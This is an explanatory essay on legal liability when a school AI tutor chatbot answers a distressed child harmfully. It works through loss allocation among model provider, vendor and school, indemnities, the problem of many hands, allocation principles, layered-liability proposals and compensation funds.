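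Section 230, a 1996 federal law, protects online services from liability for information that somebody else provided, such as a user's post on a forum. It fits a chatbot poorly because it doesn't protect content that the company helped to create, and a model generates new text in its replies. The law's two sponsors have said that it doesn't cover generative AI, although their view doesn't bind courts. Section 230 played no part in Conway's ruling.

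A vendor has a slightly better Section 230 argument than a company that runs its own model, because it could say that the model provider created the reply and the tutor only passed it along. But the vendor wrote the hidden instructions that shaped the reply, and a company partly responsible for creating content loses the protection. A vendor that resold access to a chatbot without adding instructions or filters might have a stronger defence than one that tried to make the chatbot suitable for children.

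### California's AB 316

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by claiming that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This covers model providers, vendors and schools. The law doesn't create a new right to sue, and students suing under another state's law can't rely on it.

In the girl's case, no defendant could avoid liability by arguing that no person wrote or chose the model's reply. She would still have to prove her claim in the usual way, and the defendants could still argue that their product didn't cause the injury, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was at fault. The vendor may blame the model provider for the reply, the provider may blame the vendor's instructions, and both may blame the school for leaving the chatbot on at night.

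## Dividing one loss: a worked example

A student can win against the model provider, the vendor and the school and still recover only part of her loss. The amount depends on which of them can pay and on what the companies had already promised each other. The example below uses an invented claim with round numbers.

### One claim, three payouts

Suppose the girl practising fractions sends her message at nine in the evening, the chatbot answers it badly, and she comes to lasting harm. A court puts her loss, mostly the cost of future care, at $3.0 million. It divides the fault like this:

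- **Model provider, 40% ($1.2 million).** Its own tests had shown that the model often mishandled such messages.
- **Vendor, 40% ($1.2 million).** It never tested the model on such messages, and it sent its alerts only to an app.
- **School, 20% ($0.6 million).** It left the chatbot on at night with nobody reading the alerts.

Only the model provider can pay its share in full. The vendor has $1.0 million of insurance and no other assets worth seizing, and a state law caps the school's liability at $0.1 million.

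The example ignores lawyers' fees, which often take about a third of an American award. It also assumes that the court blames neither the girl nor her parents, that the vendor's policy has no AI exclusion, and that the insurer pays the vendor's own legal costs on top of the $1.0 million.

| | Several liability | Joint and several liability between the companies | Several liability, with the vendor indemnifying the model provider |
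|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider pays | $1.2 million | $1.9 million | $0.7 million, after reimbursement |
| Vendor's insurer pays | $1.0 million | $1.0 million | $1.0 million |
| School pays | $0.1 million | $0.1 million | $0.1 million |
| Student collects | $2.3 million | $3.0 million | $1.8 million |
| Student goes without | $0.7 million | Nothing | $1.2 million |

Under several liability, each defendant owes only its own share, so the student bears whatever the vendor can't pay and the school doesn't have to pay. Under joint and several liability, she can collect the whole $3.0 million from either company. The model provider then has to pay whatever the vendor's policy and the school's capped payment don't cover, which is $0.7 million more than its own share.

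In the last column, liability is several again, but the vendor has promised to reimburse the model provider for claims like this one, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard terms arguably require. The model provider pays the student $1.2 million and asks the vendor to reimburse it. The vendor now owes $1.2 million each to the student and the model provider, but has only $1.0 million to pay both. If its insurer splits the money equally, the student gets $0.5 million from the vendor instead of $1.0 million.

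The payments by the vendor's insurer and the school do not change from column to column. The rules only move money between the student and the model provider. The indemnity moves $0.5 million from her to the provider, under a contract she did not sign.

A model provider could defend the indemnity by saying that the vendor chose to sell to schools and got a lower price for the model in exchange for the clause. That is a reasonable bargain between two businesses that can both pay. If this vendor had $2.4 million, it could pay both debts and the indemnity would cost the student nothing. The clause hurts her because the vendor promised more than it could pay.

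The indemnity also doesn't reduce what she recovers under joint and several liability, because the model provider must pay whatever she can't collect elsewhere. The vendor's $1.0 million is used up no matter who receives it.

Her payout therefore depends heavily on where she lives. In the EU, the companies would be jointly liable. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) describes how American product liability traditionally held everyone in the chain of sale liable in a similar way. Many states have since cut this back. In Texas, a defendant generally owes the whole loss only if it bears more than half of the responsibility, so neither company here would owe all of it. California generally makes defendants jointly liable for financial losses such as medical bills, but each defendant owes only its own share of damages for pain and suffering.

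### Who reaches the vendor's insurance first

The equal split is an assumption, and in some places a generous one. *First Come, First Served* (2022), a 50-state survey by the law firm MWL, found that courts take different approaches when a policy is too small to cover every claim. An article in the defence lawyers' magazine *For The Defense* (2013) cites New York and New Jersey rulings that let an insurer settle with some claimants and leave nothing for the rest. If the insurer paid the student first, she would collect $2.3 million in total, as if the indemnity didn't exist. If it paid the model provider first, she would collect $1.3 million. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2024) found no clear rule in California, where many of these companies are headquartered.

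The student may be able to claim first, because a company can often demand reimbursement only after it has paid. But a model provider starts incurring legal costs when she sues, and the indemnity usually covers those too. If the provider claimed $0.3 million in legal costs on top of its $1.2 million and the insurer divided the money in proportion to the debts, her total would fall to about $1.74 million.

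A court might refuse to let the two claims compete. In *In the Matter of the Complaint of Universal Towing Company* (8th Cir. 1979), a towing company's employee fell from a barge into the Mississippi and drowned. Shipping law let the towing company limit its liability to the value of its vessels, which it put at $85,000. The man's widow claimed on that fund, and so did the company in control of the barges, which wanted an indemnity for anything it had to pay her. The court treated the two as a single claim because the barge company could recover only what she could have recovered herself. The barge company's legal fees were a separate claim, and she agreed to let the fund pay those first.

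The ruling is of limited help to the student because it decided where the widow could sue, not how to share out the money. Its reasoning also fits joint liability best, where both claims concern the same debt. Under several liability, the model provider is asking for its own $1.2 million share, which the student could never have collected from the vendor.

The wording of the vendor's policy also affects who can claim on it. According to Maynard Nexsen's *"Other Insurance" Issues with Additional Insureds and Indemnity*, business contracts often require the party giving an indemnity to add the other party to its insurance. The model provider could then claim on the vendor's policy directly. Other policies exclude liabilities that a business takes on by contract. Here, that exclusion would keep the whole $1.0 million for the student.

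### The problem of many hands

The court in the example divided the fault easily, which is unrealistic. The political theorist Dennis Thompson described the difficulty in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980) and called it the problem of many hands. Many officials contribute to a government decision in different ways, so it is hard to say that any one of them is morally responsible for the result.

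The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1996, because teams build software and often use parts that other organisations wrote. She named three more barriers to accountability, all of which would come up in the girl's case. People treat bugs as inevitable, as a vendor does when it argues that no filter catches everything. They blame the computer, a defence that California now forbids. And companies claim ownership of their software while disclaiming liability for it, as model providers do with their "as is" clauses. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, argues that societies never dealt with these barriers and that machine learning has made the consequences more serious.

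An AI product makes the problem harder because the people involved work for separate companies. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, call the limit of what each company can see its "accountability horizon". A company usually knows which companies it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those companies deal with, but little beyond that. Cobbe and colleagues conclude that in many cases nobody knows enough about both how a system was made and how it is used to assess its risks reliably.

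*Position is Power* (2025) points out that each organisation in the chain can add its own instructions to a model and sees only those. The provider may have told the model to be warm, the vendor to stick to maths, and the school to keep answers short. Each instruction is harmless on its own, but together they might lead the model to give a child in distress a cheerful one-line reply and then another fractions question.

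Braham and van Hees (2009) argue in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* that claims of an unavoidable gap in individual responsibility are "too quick". In *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014), Thompson recommends narrowing the gap by describing the failure more precisely. Nobody alone caused the girl's injury, but somebody at the vendor decided that alerts would go only to an app, and somebody at the school left the evening hours switched on. Thompson also rejects the excuse that an official couldn't have foreseen a particular subordinate's mistake when mistakes of that kind are common. It was easy to predict that some teachers wouldn't open an app at nine in the evening.

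Thompson accepts that even then the harm can exceed the sum of everyone's individual faults. He proposes appointing specific people to oversee the design of the whole organisation and holding them responsible if they neglect it. For a classroom chatbot, the vendor and the school could each name one person responsible for the full route from a child's message to an adult who acts on it. This would not help the girl, but a court hearing a later case would know who was responsible for that route.

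### Six principles for setting the shares

Lawyers and philosophers have proposed several grounds for dividing a loss, and each leads to a different division in the girl's case. The shares below are judgement calls. The last column assumes several liability, no indemnity, and the same limits on what the vendor and the school can pay.

| Principle | Model provider | Vendor | School | Student collects |
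|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | 40% | 40% | 20% | $2.3 million |
| Control | 30% | 40% | 30% | $2.0 million |
| Knowledge | 60% | 30% | 10% | $2.8 million |
| Profit | 20% | 80% | 0% | $1.6 million |
| Cheapest prevention | 0% | 100% | 0% | $1.0 million |
| Ability to pay | 100% | 0% | 0% | $3.0 million |

Most American courts already divide negligence losses by fault. This matches ordinary ideas of blame and gives everyone a reason to be careful. But fault is hard to prove here, because a student can hardly show which training decision made a model with billions of parameters answer her badly. As a result, the company with the most opaque product may look the least at fault.

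Courts can avoid some of this difficulty by comparing products. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) cites child-safety tests by KORA, whose results Emma's parents also use. On emotional grooming and manipulation, scores ranged from 0% for Grok 4 to 90% for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI's older GPT-4o scored 8%, and GPT-5.4, which came after GPT-5.2, scored 77%. Newer models have since replaced these, but gaps that large suggest that a safer model was available, which is evidence against both the provider of a low-scoring model and a vendor that picked it.

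**Control.** Holding a party responsible for something it couldn't change seems unfair and is also ineffective. Gardhouse and colleagues note that software companies have sometimes pushed risk management onto users who lacked practical control, which can make that management less effective. In the girl's case, the school's share rises because it could have closed the chatbot at 4 p.m.

But companies could owe less by arranging to have less control. A provider that never reviews its vendors, for example, would owe less than one that does. The best solution is to count the control each party could reasonably have had. If the vendor sold the evening cut-off only in a more expensive plan, part of the school's 30% should shift to the vendor.

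**Knowledge.** The model provider's share is largest here because it had seen the test results. The school knew least, but not because it was lazy. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons why the user of an AI system may not know its risks: suppliers keep them confidential, suppliers haven't noticed them, or the risks appear only when several companies' technology is combined.

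Taken literally, this principle would let a provider owe less by running no tests, so courts usually ask what a party knew or should have known. Any company that sells a chatbot for children should know how it responds to talk of self-harm. That raises the vendor's share too, since it could have run a few hundred test messages in an afternoon.

**Profit.** Whoever earns money from a risky activity should bear the losses it causes. The law site Jotwell's review of the Cobbe paper notes that the problem of many hands has already led to arguments for strict liability and for "enterprise liability", which charges a business for the typical risks of its activity. Suppose the district pays the vendor $5 per pupil and the vendor passes $1 to the model provider. If the loss is divided in proportion to the money each company keeps, the vendor bears 80%.

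The result looks odd because a company's revenue from a pupil has little to do with what it did to her. If courts counted profit instead of revenue, a start-up that loses money on every customer would owe nothing. Profit is better used to justify making businesses liable at all than to calculate their shares. It explains why the two companies, rather than the child, should bear the risk of harm that happens without anyone being careless.

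The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should reduce the total cost of accidents and of avoiding them, and should therefore assign a loss to the "cheapest cost avoider". Suppose the vendor could spend $20,000 on a default that closes the chatbot at 4 p.m. unless a school names someone to read the evening alerts. If its 500 schools each had to change the setting themselves, it would take $60 of staff time per school, or $30,000 in total, and some schools would forget. Retraining the model would cost $2 million. The vendor therefore looks like the cheapest cost avoider.

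However, the answer depends on whose pupils one counts. If the retrained model protected the pupils of 200 vendors, it would cost $10,000 per vendor, half the price of the new default. According to *The Economics of Strict Liability*, the economist Mario Rizzo objected on similar grounds that courts can't reliably identify the cheaper cost avoider in a changing world, and he preferred simple strict liability. Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff had offered an easier test in 1972. The court decides who was in the best position to compare the costs and act on the answer, without having to work out the cheapest precaution itself. For a classroom product, that party is usually the vendor and sometimes the provider.

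A more serious weakness is that the cheapest avoider may not be able to pay for the whole loss. Suppose another precaution costs $20,000 and cuts the chance of this $3.0 million loss by one percentage point. It saves society an expected $30,000, but the vendor and its insurer can lose at most $1.0 million, so it saves them only $10,000 and they have no financial reason to buy it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that where several parties can each reduce a risk, exempting one of them encourages it to spend too little on precautions. Both points favour giving the provider some share of the loss even when the vendor had the cheaper fix.

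**Ability to pay.** The student needs the money, and a large company can absorb a loss that would ruin a family. But being rich isn't wrongdoing, and this principle would leave the vendor and the school paying nothing. It could also encourage vendors to carry as little insurance as possible.

These objections are strong when ability to pay is used to set the shares, but much weaker when it only decides who bears a shortfall. Somebody has to lose the $0.2 million that the vendor can't pay. The model provider chose to do business with this vendor and could have asked to see its insurance, while the student could do neither. Joint liability would give providers a reason to check vendors' insurance, though small vendors would probably pay more for access, and some might not get it.

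A court could therefore reasonably divide the loss between the defendants by fault, taking account of each one's control and knowledge, and then make the companies jointly liable to the student. She would then collect $3.0 million as long as the provider bore some fault, and the exact percentages would matter only to the companies and their insurers.

### Proposals to follow the layers

Several recent proposals would divide responsibility according to the layers of an AI system. The most developed is by Hilbert, a communication scholar at the University of California, Davis, who has given expert testimony in litigation over social media algorithms and AI. Hilbert observes that people make deliberate choices at every stage, so nobody can treat a harmful reply as the machine's own act. The five layers are choosing what the model optimises for, training it, deploying it, using it, and watching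 for harm afterwards. Each party's share depends on how specific its choices were and how foreseeable the harm was.

In the girl's case, the model provider would be responsible for the first two layers, including the failures that its tests had revealed. The vendor and the school would share the third. If the vendor's instructions or missing safeguards had caused most of the harm, responsibility would shift from the provider towards the vendor. Hilbert would apply joint and several liability where several choices together produced a harm that nobody can separate into parts. The girl's injury is such a harm, so she would collect the full $3.0 million.

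The scheme is less helpful on the split between vendor and school because it puts both in the same layer. It also gives end users some of the duty to watch for harm. That makes sense for an accountant who checks a chatbot's sums but not for a thirteen-year-old, so a court would have to assign her share of the duty to the adults around her.

Blycha and colleagues similarly propose that whoever controls a failed layer should be liable for it. They add that recording a downstream company as the system's owner shouldn't by itself make that company responsible for layers it can't control. A model provider therefore couldn't avoid liability by pointing out that the vendor's name is on the product.

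Reed and colleagues, who write more about regulation than compensation, would keep the organisation that uses the AI as the main responsible party. Developers and intermediaries would also be responsible, according to their contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. When a school uses the AI, this leaves the most responsibility with the school, whose liability is capped. Microsoft, which sells AI to schools, funded the research, though Reed and colleagues state that the views are their own.

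*The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, 2026) proposes shifting the burden of proof. A developer that kept its methods closed would have to show that its model did not cause a reported harm. One that registered its training practices with a public authority would be judged against a recognised standard. Shifting the burden would help the girl, who can't inspect the model. It would also put pressure on providers to keep children's conversations as evidence, which conflicts with zero data retention. Singhal accepts that the proposal would slow AI development.

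### Compensation funds

The worked claim makes the present system look better than it is, because it assumes that somebody pays. *What Comes After Harm?* (2025) catalogued responses to reported AI incidents and found compensation in 65 incidents (6.13%). AI companies were the main payers, in 53 cases. Many of the other incidents may have caused no loss that money could repair, but the figure suggests that a $3.0 million award would be exceptional.

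A compensation fund would pay injured students without deciding who was at fault. *Acting with AI* (2026) notes that such proposals put less weight on dividing fault finely, especially where it is hard to establish who caused or could have foreseen the harm. Hilbert points to three American models:

- **Vaccines.** A tax on every dose pays for injuries, and claimants benefit from presumptions about cause. The fund makes about 60% of its awards through settlements in which the government doesn't find that the vaccine caused the injury.
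- **Nuclear power.** Every operator must contribute to a common insurance pool.
- **Polluted land.** Under the Superfund law, companies that contributed to the pollution are liable for cleaning it up, and each has to prove that its share is smaller if it wants to pay less.

Suppose model providers and vendors paid 50 cents a year for each of 20 million pupils. The fund would collect $10 million a year, enough to cover three losses like the girl's. If it paid only what students couldn't collect in court under several liability, each such case would cost it $0.7 million, and the $10 million would cover fourteen. The companies would still pay for their own faults, so this kind of fund should also do less to weaken their incentive to prevent harm.

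A flat levy would charge a careful vendor as much as a careless one. *Acting with AI* suggests that insurers could set premiums based on conversation records and a system's safeguards, and a fund could adjust its levy in the same way. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes compensating for a harm from stopping it, correcting it and preventing the next one. A payment from a fund only compensates, so somebody else would still have to make the vendor change its alerts.

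Deciding who qualifies would be harder than it is for vaccines. Some teenagers harm themselves without ever using a chatbot, and a fund that paid for every case involving a chatbot would soon run out of money. One option is the standard Hilbert describes for radiation exposure, under which a claimant is paid if the exposure is as likely as not to have caused the illness. To apply this standard to chatbots, the fund would need a rule that vendors keep the conversations.

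Scholars also disagree about who should back a fund. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) finds considerable academic support for compensation without fault in cases like these, but much less for schemes that the state underwrites completely, except where the government is deeply involved in the risky activity, for instance by deploying the AI itself. A public school that assigns a chatbot as homework comes close to that, which is a good argument for the state to contribute, particularly where its own law caps what the school must pay.

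Any top-up fund would have to deal with indemnities. If the vendor in the example had indemnified the model provider, the student's shortfall would grow from $0.7 million to $1.2 million, and the fund's $10 million would cover eight students instead of fourteen. The extra $0.5 million per case would in effect reimburse the model provider. A legislature could prevent this by barring companies from collecting on an indemnity from a vendor's insurance until the injured student has received everything the vendor owes her.
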